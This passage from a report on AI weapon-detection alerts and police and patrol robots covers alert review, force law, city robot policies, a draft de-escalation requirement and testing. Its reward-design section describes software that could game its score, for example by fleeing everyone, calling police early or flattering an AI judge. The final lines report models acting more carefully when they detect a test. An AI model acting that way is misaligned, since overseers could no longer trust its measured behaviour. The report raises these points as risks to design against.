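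A human reviewer is more likely to catch such errors, because people did best on the visual questions and the models did worst on them. People also make mistakes. Individual volunteers answered about 91 percent of the questions in the final set correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try score.

### Recognizing a gun and judging what someone means to do

Even a perfect gun detector would identify only the gun, not the intent of the person holding it. It would flag a security guard's pistol and a student's drill-team rifle. In the calculation above, all ten guns count as correct alerts, although perhaps none belongs to an attacker.

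*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and police send in a drone, which sees a woman shoot a man with a rifle and fires a Taser at her. A sharper camera wouldn't reveal that the shooting was part of a game. People make this mistake too, and Colledanchise cites the case of a disabled man with a toy gun whom police in Sweden shot dead.

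The same limit applies to license plate alerts. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes an audit of Los Angeles police cameras in August and September 2025. Officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, but the cars were not stolen. In many cases the owner had recovered the car and nobody had taken its plate off the list. The cameras had read those plates correctly, so someone would have had to call the agency that listed the car to find the error, since rereading the plate wouldn't have revealed it.

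Los Angeles police recovered 337 stolen cars through the system in the same two months. But 161 alerts were for cars that were not stolen, and officers often respond to an alert with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup and order the driver out.

To judge intent, a reviewer needs to know what is happening around the flagged object. Four teenagers sitting and eating after practice look different from a person walking toward a door with a rifle. A single cropped image leaves out most of this context, so the reviewer should see the whole scene and some video from before the alert.

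### The case for sending officers at once

Vendors and schools have a serious argument for speed. Someone who sees a gun in a parking lot before the first shot could lock the doors and call the police in time to prevent a massacre. Missing one real attacker would be far worse than frightening several innocent students. A school official quoted by ArcaMax also pointed out that metal detectors produce false positives, and said that is why people check the alerts.

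The times from Kenwood give a rough idea of how long a review could delay police. Reviewers took up to two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal contacted the school's officer. If the gun had been real, police called at 7:04 might have arrived at about 7:10, and police called after the review at about 7:12. In a shooting, that two-minute delay could lead to several more deaths.

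Before the review finishes, staff can immediately lock the doors, and an officer already in the building can move to a position with a clear view. A dispatcher could also send patrol cars, with instructions to stay out of sight until the reviewers finish. Sending the cars early would recover most of the two minutes, but it is practical only if alerts are rare. A department that sent cars to 19 false alarms a day would soon start responding more slowly.

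Nobody should wait for a reviewer when there is separate evidence of an attack, such as gunshots or a 911 call from someone who can see the gunman. The decision is hard when an image is the only reason to think anyone is in danger, because early warning and review are both most valuable then.

None of this justifies what happened at Kenwood. The review ended 17 minutes before the police arrived, and there was no longer an emergency that required a fast response.

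### Who checks the alert and what officers hear

A buyer should name the people who may confirm an alert and keep at least one of them on duty whenever the software is running, including evenings. They should not work for the vendor, whose staff have an interest in showing that the product finds guns and may not know the school. Baltimore County had such people, and they did their job. Only they should be allowed to request police because of an alert, though a principal who sees a gun in person should still call 911.

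The person who confirms an alert should state what they checked. In San Francisco, Kim treated his colleagues' silence as confirmation. A rule that no officer stops a car until someone has read the full plate aloud would have revealed that the confirmation was missing.

Officers also need to know where a report came from. At Kenwood, a canceled software alert had become "a suspicious person with a weapon" by the time police responded, which sounds as if a witness had seen a gun. *Omnilert Litigation*, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The committee represents the students, but its advice is sensible for any department.

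The software's confidence score would be a poor way to express the uncertainty. According to the lawsuit, Omnilert's software gave the chip bag a score of 90 percent. An officer would naturally take that to mean a nine-in-ten chance of a gun, although nearly all of the district's alerts were false. Unless the vendor can show that alerts with that score are right nine times in ten at the buyer's sites, the dispatcher should leave out the score and describe the system's record instead.

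Cautious wording may not be enough to prevent mistaken shootings. The officers in Taylor's experiment heard only that the man "appears to be holding a gun", and 62 percent of those who saw a phone fired. A more useful message would describe what the reviewer can see and what they don't know: "A school camera flagged a possible gun. The reviewer sees four students sitting down and a dark object in one student's hand, and can't tell what it is. Nobody has reported a threat." No experiment has tested whether officers who hear a message like this make fewer mistakes.

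### Making a cancellation reach the officers

After the incident, the district promised to remind staff about alerts in its annual safety training and told administrators to take concerns to its safety office. County police said they would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These reminders help only if a frightened person remembers the rule at the right moment.

A technical change would be more dependable. When reviewers cancel an alert, the system could replace the image on every phone with a notice that they found no gun. It could also send the cancellation to the police dispatch system, so a dispatcher who gets a call about the same school sees it at once. The Lawyers' Committee recommends automatic logging of this kind and wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. The committee would also require the designated reviewers to agree before anyone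 overrides a cancellation.

A screenshot would get around the first of these measures, because the software can't withdraw a copy that someone has already sent. The dispatcher's check would still show that the alert had been cancelled. At Kenwood, the cancellation came 11 minutes before the principal made contact, so even a slow check would have found it.

If officers are already on their way, the dispatcher should speak to them directly and wait for each one to acknowledge the change. The dispatcher should also name the object if the reviewers have identified it. Hearing "It's a bag of chips" gives officers a new expectation, much as the report of a phone did in Taylor's experiment, while "alert canceled" may leave them wondering what set off the alert. Reviewers who aren't sure should say so, because officers who wrongly expect a harmless object may react too late to a gun.

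Each officer in Taylor's experiment heard only one description of the object, so the results can't show whether a correction undoes a false report of a gun. A department could test this by repeating the experiment with an added group that hears about a gun first and a phone a minute later. If many of those officers still shot the man with the phone, correcting an alert while officers are on the way would be a poor substitute for checking it before sending them.

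## Writing a de-escalation requirement for a machine

Baltimore County's reviewers canceled the Kenwood alert within two minutes, but officers still went because the cancellation didn't stop anyone from acting on the alert. To prevent that kind of failure, a buyer needs written rules that state who must do what, by when, and how someone else can check that they did it.

Replacing "officer" with "robot" in a police force policy would be the quickest way to get such rules, but *Regulating Police Robots* calls this the "human analogue trap". Rules that constrain officers, such as needing a warrant to search a home, usually suit machines too, because the search does the same harm whoever carries it out. Other rules give officers extra powers because their job is dangerous. An officer who stops a suspect may pat them down for weapons, but a robot with a distant operator doesn't need that protection.

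The survey suggests asking whether a machine should do the job at all, whether it needs the freedom an officer gets, and whether the harm that prompted each restriction is still present. For a parking-lot robot, a requirement based on the answers would drop most of the permissions in a police manual, including the powers to detain and search, and keep nearly all the prohibitions.

### Hard limits, measurable duties and open judgments

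The remaining rules fall into three kinds. A hard limit is something the machine must never do, so one violation is a failure. A measurable duty has a number, a unit and a starting point, and the machine's records show whether anyone met it. An open judgment depends on facts nobody can list in advance, so the requirement names a person to make it.

Most parts of de-escalation practice need all three. The numbers in the table are starting values for testing, because no research has established the right ones.

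| Component | Hard limit | Measurable duty | Open judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, distance and cover | Never follow someone who is leaving | Stay 15 meters away and wait 30 seconds after each message | Whether waiting is still feasible |
| Talk | No threats of force | A human operator takes over within 10 seconds | What to say next |
| Considering other explanations | Software never labels a person's intent | Report one harmless explanation that fits the video | Whether anyone faces an immediate threat |
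| Supervision | No approach without a human in control | A supervisor joins within 60 seconds | Whether calling police is proportionate |
| Withdrawing | No force to protect property or the robot | Leave within 30 seconds of the supervisor's order | Whether to leave the person alone |

A ban on fitted weapons is the easiest limit to check, because an inspector can look for them, but it doesn't rule out force. In 2024, police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*. The robot's weight held him, so a requirement also has to ban physical contact.

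Banning pursuit protects people who would otherwise get hurt while running away. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*, a proposal on border robots, cites an ACLU count in which chases directly caused 44 percent of migrant deaths involving on-duty border agents between 2010 and 2021. A police drone may need a different rule because, unlike a robot in a parking lot, it can follow a car from high above, which can let officers call off a dangerous chase.

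It is easy to write a measurable duty badly. The Federation would require border robots to "maintain a distance of at least two feet" from people, and would make the device and its operator responsible for keeping that distance. Two feet might prevent a collision, but it would do little to calm anyone. The word "maintain" is also a problem, because a person can move faster than the robot. New York's Digidog has a top speed of 3.5 miles an hour, or about 1.6 meters a second, so it can't keep its distance from a man running at 5 meters a second. It can always obey a rule that limits only its own movement, such as never moving closer than 15 meters to a person.

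### The law behind "reasonable" and "immediate threat"

*Graham v. Connor* requires courts to judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. None of these factors has a numerical threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) repeated an earlier warning that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" or "on/off switch" for reasonable force, but software that decides for itself whether to use force needs a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer.

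*Barnes* also settled how far back a court may look when judging an officer's use of force. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes's car began to move, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, unable to see inside, he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because he was then clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

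The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach on May 15, 2025. It held that the totality-of-the-circumstances inquiry "has no time limit", although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can help either side, because they may make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without ruling that Felix had acted unreasonably.

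The justices also left open whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against him, so they did not decide how to treat Felix's jump. The same question would arise if a robot rolled up to a frightened man, he lunged at it, and officers then shot him. A buyer shouldn't wait for courts to answer it, and can write the requirement so that the robot's approach is itself a breach, whatever happens afterwards.

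*Barnes* is also a reason to record the whole encounter. If the recording begins when a man lunges, nobody can see that the robot had been following him for five minutes.

The legal terms apply differently when no police officer is within the person's reach. An "immediate threat to officers or others" can then only mean a threat to others. In *Tennessee v. Garner*, the Supreme Court called for a warning before deadly force "where feasible", and an officer under attack may have no time to give one. A remote operator nearly always has time, unless someone else is in danger. But the operator knows only what the camera shows, whereas the Court had in mind an officer at the scene.

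Buyers can't rely on lawsuits to enforce good practice either. Under qualified immunity, people can't recover damages from an officer unless the officer violated a "clearly established" right. *Regulating Police Robots* explains that in practice this requires an earlier case with nearly identical facts. In one case, a man couldn't recover damages after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised, because the earlier ruling against releasing a dog involved someone lying down. Robots will keep creating situations that don't match earlier cases, so a contract needs its own penalties.

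United Nations standards are stricter than the American constitutional test, though they don't bind American police directly. Under the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN congress adopted in 1990, officers should try nonviolent means first, as far as possible. Any force must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offense and to its aim. Officers may intentionally kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before using a firearm, they should also give people enough time to respond to a warning, unless waiting would put someone at serious risk or be pointless. This comes close to requiring a minimum wait, but the principles don't specify its length.

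The principles also encourage police to develop less-lethal weapons. United Nations guidance from 2020 repeats two conditions from 1990, that governments should evaluate these weapons carefully to limit the danger to uninvolved people and that they should control their use. A pepper-gel drone in a crowded school corridor would have trouble meeting the first condition. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns urged the UN Human Rights Council to set out a legal framework for armed drones and to stay involved with autonomous weapons.

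### San Francisco's reversal

San Francisco had to write a policy because a California law, Assembly Bill 481, requires police to get local approval for certain equipment. City lawmakers first proposed that "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person", according to The Independent's *Police want to give robots the power to kill people*. Anyone could tell whether police had broken this hard limit.

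On November 29, 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to approve a version of the police policy that allowed robots as a deadly force option. The San Francisco Police Department said in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to fit robots with guns, but that in "extreme circumstances" a robot could carry an explosive charge to break into a building and incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. Only the chief or one of two other senior officers could approve a potentially deadly use.

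The department was right to name the people who decide, but it classified the explosive poorly. It counted the explosive as intermediate force, or one level higher if it killed or seriously injured someone. An officer can't know what injury the explosive will cause before setting it off, so the category can't guide the decision.

Before the vote, EFF objected that police could interpret the draft's terms "critical" and "exigent" broadly enough to bring armed robots to a protest. The draft allowed deadly force only when someone's death was imminent, but it set much looser limits on when police could bring an armed robot.

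About a week after the vote, the supervisors gave in to public protest and banned deadly force by robots. EFF argues that other cities should go further, because a ban on deadly force still allows Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets. It wants rules that cover both drones and ground robots, forbid any bodily harm, and stop cities from buying armed machines.

### New York's policy and the model rules

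Since February 2026, NYPD policy has forbidden using the department's tactical ground robots for surveillance, routine patrol, traffic enforcement, crowd control, or immobilizing a vehicle or suspect. The ban on immobilization would rule out what Lubbock's operators did. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether a robot is "appropriate", and staff log the time, place, purpose, operator and authorizing officer.

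The policy's wording on weapons is weaker than it looks. It says the robots are "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry", but that describes the current machines and could change with the next purchase. A safety section adds that they "should not" serve as weapons or intentionally cause harm. The department can also describe additional uses in an addendum.

The policy doesn't require a minimum distance, a warning or a waiting time. The department also keeps no video or audio from the robots. That protects privacy, but it means outsiders can't use robot footage to check the department's claim that the robots support de-escalation. Officers' body cameras might provide part of the missing evidence.

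The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, has published a framework that covers drones and ground robots. It rules out lethal and nonlethal force, according to Governing, and permits physical contact only in special cases such as a rescue. The Policing Project's *Accountability* would require that human operators decide how a robot interacts with people and that the system log their commands automatically. Anyone who talks to a person through the robot must be human and first give their name and agency. These are good clauses to copy. But the framework calls for operators to have only "a reasonable degree of control" and leaves courts and lawmakers to define it, so a vendor could claim that one person watching 20 robots is enough.

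Other drafts show how much depends on a few words:

- Stanley (2022), an analyst at the ACLU, proposes banning weapons and any force against people, including "pushing, nudging, or pressing them".
- A 2021 New York City bill would have banned the use or "threatened use" of an armed robot, as Wood, in *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, reports. According to Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021), it would also have banned uses "substantially likely" to kill or seriously injure. An unarmed robot that pinned a man and only bruised him might have escaped both parts.
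- A New York State bill covers unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", in words Governing quotes. The 400-pound patrol robot that the city tried in the Times Square subway station could injure someone by rolling over a foot, so this might ban almost every large robot.
- The Massachusetts House voted 155 to 1 in 2026 for a bill that would ban armed robots and the use of any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. But the Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that police could still use armed robots against "imminent threats", which is the situation in which they would most want them.

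| Text | Force it rules out | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2022 | None outright | One of three senior officers | Level of force depends on the injury |
| San Francisco, after the reversal | Deadly force by robots | Nobody can approve it | Less-lethal weapons remain possible |
| New York police | Immobilizing suspects; use as a weapon | Specialist unit supervisor | No distance, wait or saved video |
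| Policing Project | Lethal and nonlethal force | Human operator | "Reasonable" control undefined |
| ACLU (Stanley) | All force, even a nudge | Elected officials approve uses | No duty to wait or talk |
| EFF | Any bodily harm, by drone or robot | Lawmakers | No duty to wait or talk |
| Federation of American Scientists | All force, detention and threats | Device and operator keep the distance | Two feet is too close |
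| Massachusetts House bill | Weapons, threats and restraint | Police, under the exceptions | "Imminent threats" exception |

A de-escalation requirement therefore has to do more than ban force, because a robot could comply fully with the ACLU's and EFF's rules while following a terrified man around a parking lot and shouting at him.

The Federation does include de-escalation for robots that bring aid to migrants. A drone might land and show a calming video, or a four-legged robot might sit down and play recordings in several languages. Both are worth testing, though a recording can't answer questions. The Federation also suggests playing a ringing-phone sound before an officer comes on the line, which is easier to adopt because it lets people know when a human is listening.

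### Should machines ever use force?

Police justify armed robots by pointing to rare but terrible events. San Francisco's chief, William Scott, called robots a last resort in an age of mass violence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill to ban armed robots, partly because it had no exception for police. Police Magazine quotes his argument that police sometimes use robots with less-lethal force to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open. Without that option, officers might have to go in themselves, and someone might die in the gunfire.

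Stanley replies that such cases are a tiny share of police uses of force. He argues that a tool that lets an operator use force without personal risk will inevitably lead to too much force, and that a poor signal or a hacker could result in force against the wrong person. After the Dallas bombing, the ACLU accepted that remote lethal force can be constitutional but still thought arming police robots was dangerous. It also noted that vendors were citing Dallas in their sales pitches.

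Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Governing that armed robots might be appropriate in some situation, but that there isn't enough evidence yet, so he supports a moratorium. *Regulating Police Robots*, which he co-wrote, objects to relying on a ban alone because lawmakers might hurriedly repeal it, leaving no rules in place, if it ever stopped police from saving many lives.

Nobody has measured how many lives armed robots would save or how often police would misuse them. But the police argument for arming robots is about tactical robots at planned standoffs. It gives almost no support to arming patrol robots, which mostly encounter people who have done nothing wrong. Banning weapons on patrol robots would limit police very little, and evidence from New York and elsewhere that strict shooting rules reduce shootings suggests written limits can work.

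The choice is harder for standoffs, and the police case is strongest for tear gas. A city that keeps the option could adopt the four conditions in *Regulating Police Robots*: a strong duty to de-escalate, force only where it replaces something more lethal, a weapon that stays locked until a supervisor approves its use, and an independent public review of every use. The second condition would have ruled out the Dallas bomb, which a grand jury found justified. It might have allowed the gas in Lubbock, but police would have had to show that pinning the man replaced deadly force.

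A ban also needs an exception for helpful acts that involve no contact with the person. Los Angeles County deputies used a robot to take a suspect's gun in 2016, and Sacramento's drone pulled away a knife with a magnet. Stanley's broader statement that robots should never "control" people might forbid both. A clause that lets an operator remove a weapon without touching the person, on a named commander's order, would allow both.

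There is more agreement about machines that would use force without a human deciding to. *Regulating Police Robots* calls autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter", and San Francisco's police asked only for robots under an officer's control.

### A requirement for a patrol robot

Suppose a security company runs an unarmed patrol robot in a shopping-center parking lot. At night its camera picks out a man holding a knife, 40 meters away, with nobody else in the lot. The buyer could write:

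1. The robot carries no weapon and has no mount, wiring or software for one. It never touches, blocks or corners a person. (Hard limit)
2. Nobody uses the robot to threaten force, or asks police to use force to protect the robot or other property. (Hard limit)
3. When the software or the operator sees a possible weapon, the robot stops. It never moves to within 15 meters of the person or follows them. If the person is closer or comes toward it, the robot backs away without approaching anyone else, or stays still. (Hard limit)
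4. Within 10 seconds, a human operator takes over its movement and speech. Until then it stays silent and moves only to back away. (Measurable duty)
5. The operator gives their name and employer, explains that a human is speaking, and asks whether the person needs help before asking them to do anything. The robot's screen shows the same words. (Measurable duty)
6. After each message, the operator waits at least 30 seconds before repeating it or asking for something else, unless the person answers. Nobody treats silence as refusal. (Measurable duty)
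7. Within 60 seconds, the supervisor on duty joins the call, and the log records their name. The supervisor decides whether anyone faces an immediate threat, whether waiting is still feasible, and whether calling police is proportionate. If someone is attacking a person, anyone watching calls 911 at once and the wait in clause 6 ends. (Open judgment)
8. Whoever calls police reports how the alert began, what the video shows, who else is there, and one harmless explanation that fits. (Measurable duty)
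9. The system saves video, sound, the robot's position and all messages, from five minutes before the alert until the robot leaves. It deletes them after 90 days unless someone complains or an investigation needs them. (Measurable duty)

Clause 5 starts with a question because holding a knife isn't an attack. The man may have been opening boxes behind a store. The operator could begin: "Hello, I'm Dana from Northgate Security. I'm a person talking to you through this robot. Are you all right?" That takes about 8 seconds to say. If Dana takes over at 10 seconds and the man doesn't reply, she finishes at 18, waits until 48, and finishes a second message before the supervisor joins at 60. A recorded order on a five-second loop would have played about ten times by then.

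If he says he has been cutting cardboard, Dana can thank him and send the robot away. If he talks about killing himself, she can keep talking with him while the supervisor looks for a crisis team. If he hits the robot, clause 2 bars the company's staff from asking police to use force in response.

### A bystander 20 meters away

Now suppose a woman is walking to her car, 20 meters from the man. If he ran at her at 5 meters a second, he would reach her in 4 seconds, less than the 5 seconds budgeted earlier for a short warning and a response. The robot can't stop him, so her safety depends on getting her to move away before he does anything.

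As written, the requirement gets this wrong, because clause 5 has the operator speak to the man first. It needs a tenth clause:

10. If anyone else is within 40 meters of the person, the operator first asks them to move away. The supervisor may call police before the person with the knife has answered. (Measurable duty, with an open judgment)

If she walks away at an ordinary 1.4 meters a second, she will be 41 meters from him after 15 seconds, and he would then need 8 seconds to reach her. The wording of the instruction matters because he can hear it too. The machine can ask her to move without accusing him by saying "Would the woman by the blue car please walk back to the store entrance?" rather than "Get away from him, he has a knife," which implies an attack that hasn't happened.

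The robot shouldn't drive between them. At Digidog's top speed, it would cover about 6 meters in the 4 seconds available, so it would usually arrive too late, and the sudden movement could alarm him. For a machine this slow, the ban on blocking people gives up almost nothing. The ban would need to be reconsidered for a fast drone.

The supervisor should decide whether the woman faces an immediate threat. A man standing still and looking at the ground probably isn't about to attack her, while one who walks toward her shouting may be. Software can help by showing the distance between them and whether it is shrinking, but it shouldn't use that information to classify the threat itself.

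### A man who doesn't answer

In the second variation, the man is alone again but doesn't respond to Dana. He could be deaf, drunk, wearing headphones, unable to understand English or unwilling to talk to a robot. Clause 6 stops her from treating his silence as defiance, and the screen gives him another way to understand her if he is looking at it. She can try another language, or move the robot into his view while keeping it at least 15 meters from him.

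The clauses set a minimum wait but no maximum. Dana could obey them perfectly and send a polite message every 30 seconds for an hour while the man bled or slipped into unconsciousness. As deputies in Sacramento found, someone who doesn't respond may not be fully conscious. So the requirement needs another clause:

11. If the person hasn't responded within 3 minutes of the first message, the supervisor decides whether they may need medical help and records the reason. (Measurable duty, with an open judgment)

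Calling an ambulance may bring police too, since a dispatcher who hears about a knife will probably send them. Clause 8 matters most in that case. "A man with a knife is refusing commands" and "A man with a knife hasn't responded, and we don't know if he can hear us" describe the same video, but the second gives officers a reason to try something other than shouting.

### How each clause could fail

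A vendor or a tired operator could follow the letter of every clause and still defeat its purpose.

| Clause | How someone could game it, or how it could fail | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No weapon or contact | The vendor calls pepper gel a "deterrent", or parks the robot across the only exit | Define weapons by their effect, and count a blocked exit as blocking a person |
| 2. No force for property | Staff report a broken camera as an "assault" | Make the report state whether any person was hurt or in danger |
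| 3. Distance | The sensor misjudges 15 meters in the dark, or two robots surround the person | Check with a separate instrument, and apply the limits to all robots together |
| 4. Human takes over | An operator watching 20 robots clicks "accept" and looks elsewhere | Allow one live incident per operator, and log their first action |
| 5. Human speaks | The company plays a recording or a synthetic voice | Require live speech, and have auditors listen to samples |
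| 6. Wait | The clock starts when the message begins, or a siren fills the pause | Start the clock when the message ends, and count lights and sirens as messages |
| 7. Supervisor decides | The supervisor approves whatever the operator suggests | Require the facts behind each decision, and compare them with the video |
| 8. Report to police | Staff paste in the same harmless explanation every time | Check whether the explanation fits the video |
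| 9. Records | Files disappear after the worst incidents | Treat a missing file as a breach |
| 10. Bystander | Operators use any distant shopper as an excuse to rush the man | State that a bystander doesn't shorten his 30 seconds unless the supervisor finds an immediate threat |
| 11. No answer | Supervisors call an ambulance every time to protect themselves | Review how many calls found someone who needed help |

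Most of these repairs depend on someone outside the company looking at the records. The Policing Project recommends routine audits by a public body, such as an inspector general, and would require vendors to be able to disable robots that an agency misuses. But a vendor may hesitate to switch off a paying customer's machines. The Federation similarly notes that manufacturers' own bans on harming people have no enforcement mechanism. A buyer could let the auditor suspend the robot, and could withhold part of the fee for any month in which the robot broke a hard limit or a record was missing.

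## Training and testing the system

An auditor can catch a breach of the parking-lot requirement only after someone has encountered the robot. Before then, the vendor has to build software that follows the rules, the security company has to train operators such as Dana, and the buyer has to test the software and the operators.

### What the software could learn from

Police departments have a lot of body-camera footage that could be used for training, but a video shows only what an officer did and what happened next. If an officer shouts at a man with a knife and the man drops it 20 seconds later, the video doesn't show whether he would have dropped it sooner or attacked if the officer had spoken quietly. Software trained to copy the officer would learn to shout even if speaking quietly would have worked better.

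More footage doesn't solve the problem of identifying which tactics calm people, because officers adapt to the person in front of them. If they mostly speak quietly to people who are already calm, the footage will include thousands of quiet conversations that end peacefully, even if speaking quietly never calmed anyone.

The choice of footage adds another bias. For *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 videos from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook and kept 1,500 police encounters. Their filter required some escalation, so it removed many of the uneventful encounters that make up most of a patrol robot's work. For *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026) picked high-action clips from footage held by Chicago's police oversight agency. Both choices suited the researchers' purposes, but a robot trained on such footage could predict trouble too often.

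Hand-written rules are easier to check. Anyone can read "never move to within 15 meters" and test whether the robot obeys it, but nobody can write a rule for everything a frightened man might say. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) combines a rule-based agent with a language model in a simulated child that helpline counselors can practice with. In a patrol robot, fixed code could similarly enforce the distance and the ban on contact, while a language model could suggest wording to the operator but could not change the code.

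### Rewarding quick compliance or no injury

Software can also learn by trial and error. It tries different actions, receives a score called a reward, and shifts toward the actions that score well. The designer's choice of reward can determine whether the software learns to threaten people or wait for them.

Suppose the software can either give a countdown or ask a question and wait. These invented figures show what happens with 100 people:

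| Result | Countdown | Ask and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Obey within 10 seconds | 80 | 40 |
| Obey later | 0 | 55 |
| Never obey | 20 | 5 |
| Injured | 4 | 1 |

If the software earns a point for each person who obeys within 10 seconds, the countdown scores 80 and waiting scores 40. If it instead loses a point for each injury, waiting scores higher, at −1 compared with −4 for the countdown.

A designer might combine the two and subtract W points for each injury. The countdown then scores 80 − 4W and waiting scores 40 − W, so waiting scores higher only if W is greater than 13.3. With a penalty of 10 points per injury, the software would still learn to give countdowns.

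Rewarding a robot when no one is injured also creates loopholes. The robot could get a perfect score by driving away from everyone, including a man who is bleeding. It could also call the police early, so that any injury happens after its part is over. The score should therefore cover everyone at the scene, including officers, until the encounter ends, even if someone else ends it. Leaving someone who needs help should also lower the score.

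Injuries are also rare, so most practice encounters would get the same score and the software would learn very little from them. A vendor may be tempted to use a more frequent signal, such as an AI judge's rating of the robot's empathy. Gupta's team used an AI judge for half of the reward when they trained a model to ask questions about police video. They warn that such a model could learn to exploit patterns in the judge's scoring instead of asking better questions. A robot might likewise learn to say "I understand how you feel" to everybody because it always scores well.

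Even a perfect empathy score would measure only how the robot talks, and Virginia Beach's officers learned to talk better without measurably reducing force.

### Language models as people in crisis

Letting a robot learn by trial and error on real people would be dangerous, so developers use language models to play the people. Hasan and colleagues trained small models on their transcripts to play civilians. Before training, the civilian played by one model answered an order to leave a car with "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." After training, the civilian refused in slang and demanded to know why the officer had made the stop.

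That model's realism score from AI judges rose from about 35 to about 61 out of 100. Two human experts, a police de-escalation instructor and a crisis intervention specialist, gave it 4.28 out of 5 across 12 scenarios. It replied in 0.38 seconds, while a larger general-purpose model took 3.5 seconds, a delay that would make an argument feel very slow.

These scores show that the lines sound right, but training also requires the simulated person to respond to how an officer treats them. The main test didn't check this well, because at every turn the model received the real officer's next line from the transcript, whatever the model had just said. The team also let an AI officer talk to the simulated civilians and measured how often the encounter de-escalated. A high rate could mean that the civilians were realistic, or only that they were easy to calm. Hasan and colleagues say nobody knows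 yet whether practice with these models improves officers' decisions or reduces force.

Counseling researchers have found that simulated people can be too easy to deal with. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts criticized a simulated client as overly agreeable, shallow and too grammatically polished, which gave trainees little practice with resistance. A newer simulated patient did better in *SimAI* (2026), where people rated its authenticity 4.60 out of 5 after interviewing it for 15 minutes. But it scored 3.63 for challenging the counselor and 3.87 for staying in role, below the best of the older systems on both. *Deep Persona* (2026) calls it an unsolved problem to keep a character psychologically coherent through a long conversation, which matters here because a standoff can last for hours.

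A vendor also benefits when simulated people are agreeable, because the robot will seem to calm everyone it meets in testing. These patients had also agreed to talk, unlike a man in a parking lot who wants the robot to go away.

Human actors play their roles better than language models do, but they are more expensive. *AnnaAgent* (2025) cites research in which trained actors simulated counseling more faithfully than virtual clients did. In another study it cites, actors who hadn't read the script beforehand seemed more realistic than those who had studied a detailed role. A vendor could use language models for thousands of cheap rehearsals, and the buyer could hire actors and give them short briefings for the robot's acceptance tests.

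Some developers will also want the language model to do the talking. *Controlled Yet Natural* mentions a study in which people perceived a language model's therapy responses much as they perceived human ones. That is encouraging about the model's wording, but *Deep Persona* notes that language models lack the accountability a therapist needs and considers them better suited to playing patients. This is another reason to keep the clause that requires a human speaker.

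### Virtual reality for officers and operators

Virtual reality (VR) lets trainees repeatedly practice situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Engel and Cherkauskas cite a 2023 study in which VR and live role-play equally improved officers' de-escalation skills for mental health crises. The review still describes the effectiveness of VR for de-escalation training as untested, presumably because skill in a scenario may not carry over to real encounters.

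Other simulation results are also a reason for caution. In Halifax, Canada, 634 officers took a one-day course called Verbal Judo. In recorded simulations, they improved on 4 of 15 behaviors, but not in their use of force. In a larger study, 1,619 officers handled scenarios better after a course from the National De-escalation Training Center, but nobody has reported whether they behaved differently at work.

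*VR Could be a Gamechanger in Police-Civilian Crisis Encounters* (Galoustian, 2024) describes a Florida Atlantic University study of how immersed officers became in VR. Immersion probably makes trainees take a scene seriously, but it doesn't show that they learned to handle it.

In virtual reality (VR) training, the choice of scenes matters more than the headset. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Three* recommends VR partly because officers can repeat a scene and then review it from several perspectives, but it warns that many vendors' programs concentrate on weapons and force. A buyer should ask for the full list of scenes and check how many a trainee can resolve by waiting.

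These studies involved officers, whose job differs from a remote operator's. The operator's job is easier to simulate in one respect, because the operator already works at a screen. The company can send acted or computer-generated scenes to Dana's normal console, with the usual delay and buttons. It can also start a drill without warning at three in the morning, when an operator is most likely to miss the 10-second deadline for taking over.

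### Testing with scenarios

The buyer should write the test scenarios and keep some secret, so the vendor can't tune the robot to pass. For the parking-lot robot, actors could play the man cutting cardboard, the man who can't hear, and the woman walking to her car. Testers would repeat each scene in the dark, in rain, and with a sleeve covering the object. After the vendor fixes a failure, testers should run new scenes as well as the old ones, since the fix may work only for the case that failed.

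Some of this work can happen on a computer, but a simulation can only return what its designers put into it.

| Question | What a simulation can do |
|---|---|
| Does the robot stop 15 meters away? | Try thousands of approaches, before a check with real sensors |
| Do the fixed limits hold when a sensor fails? | Answer most of the question, more safely than a live test |
| Does the operator take over in time? | Give a rough answer, though operators may expect a drill |
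| How often will the robot meet someone in crisis? | Nothing, without records from the site |
| Will a frightened person calm down? | Show only how the simulated person was designed to react |
| Will officers who arrive later use less force? | Test a theory, but not replace a field trial |

Some recent language models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. A model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Staged scenes contain many clues, such as tidy speech, a silent background, or the same actor appearing repeatedly.

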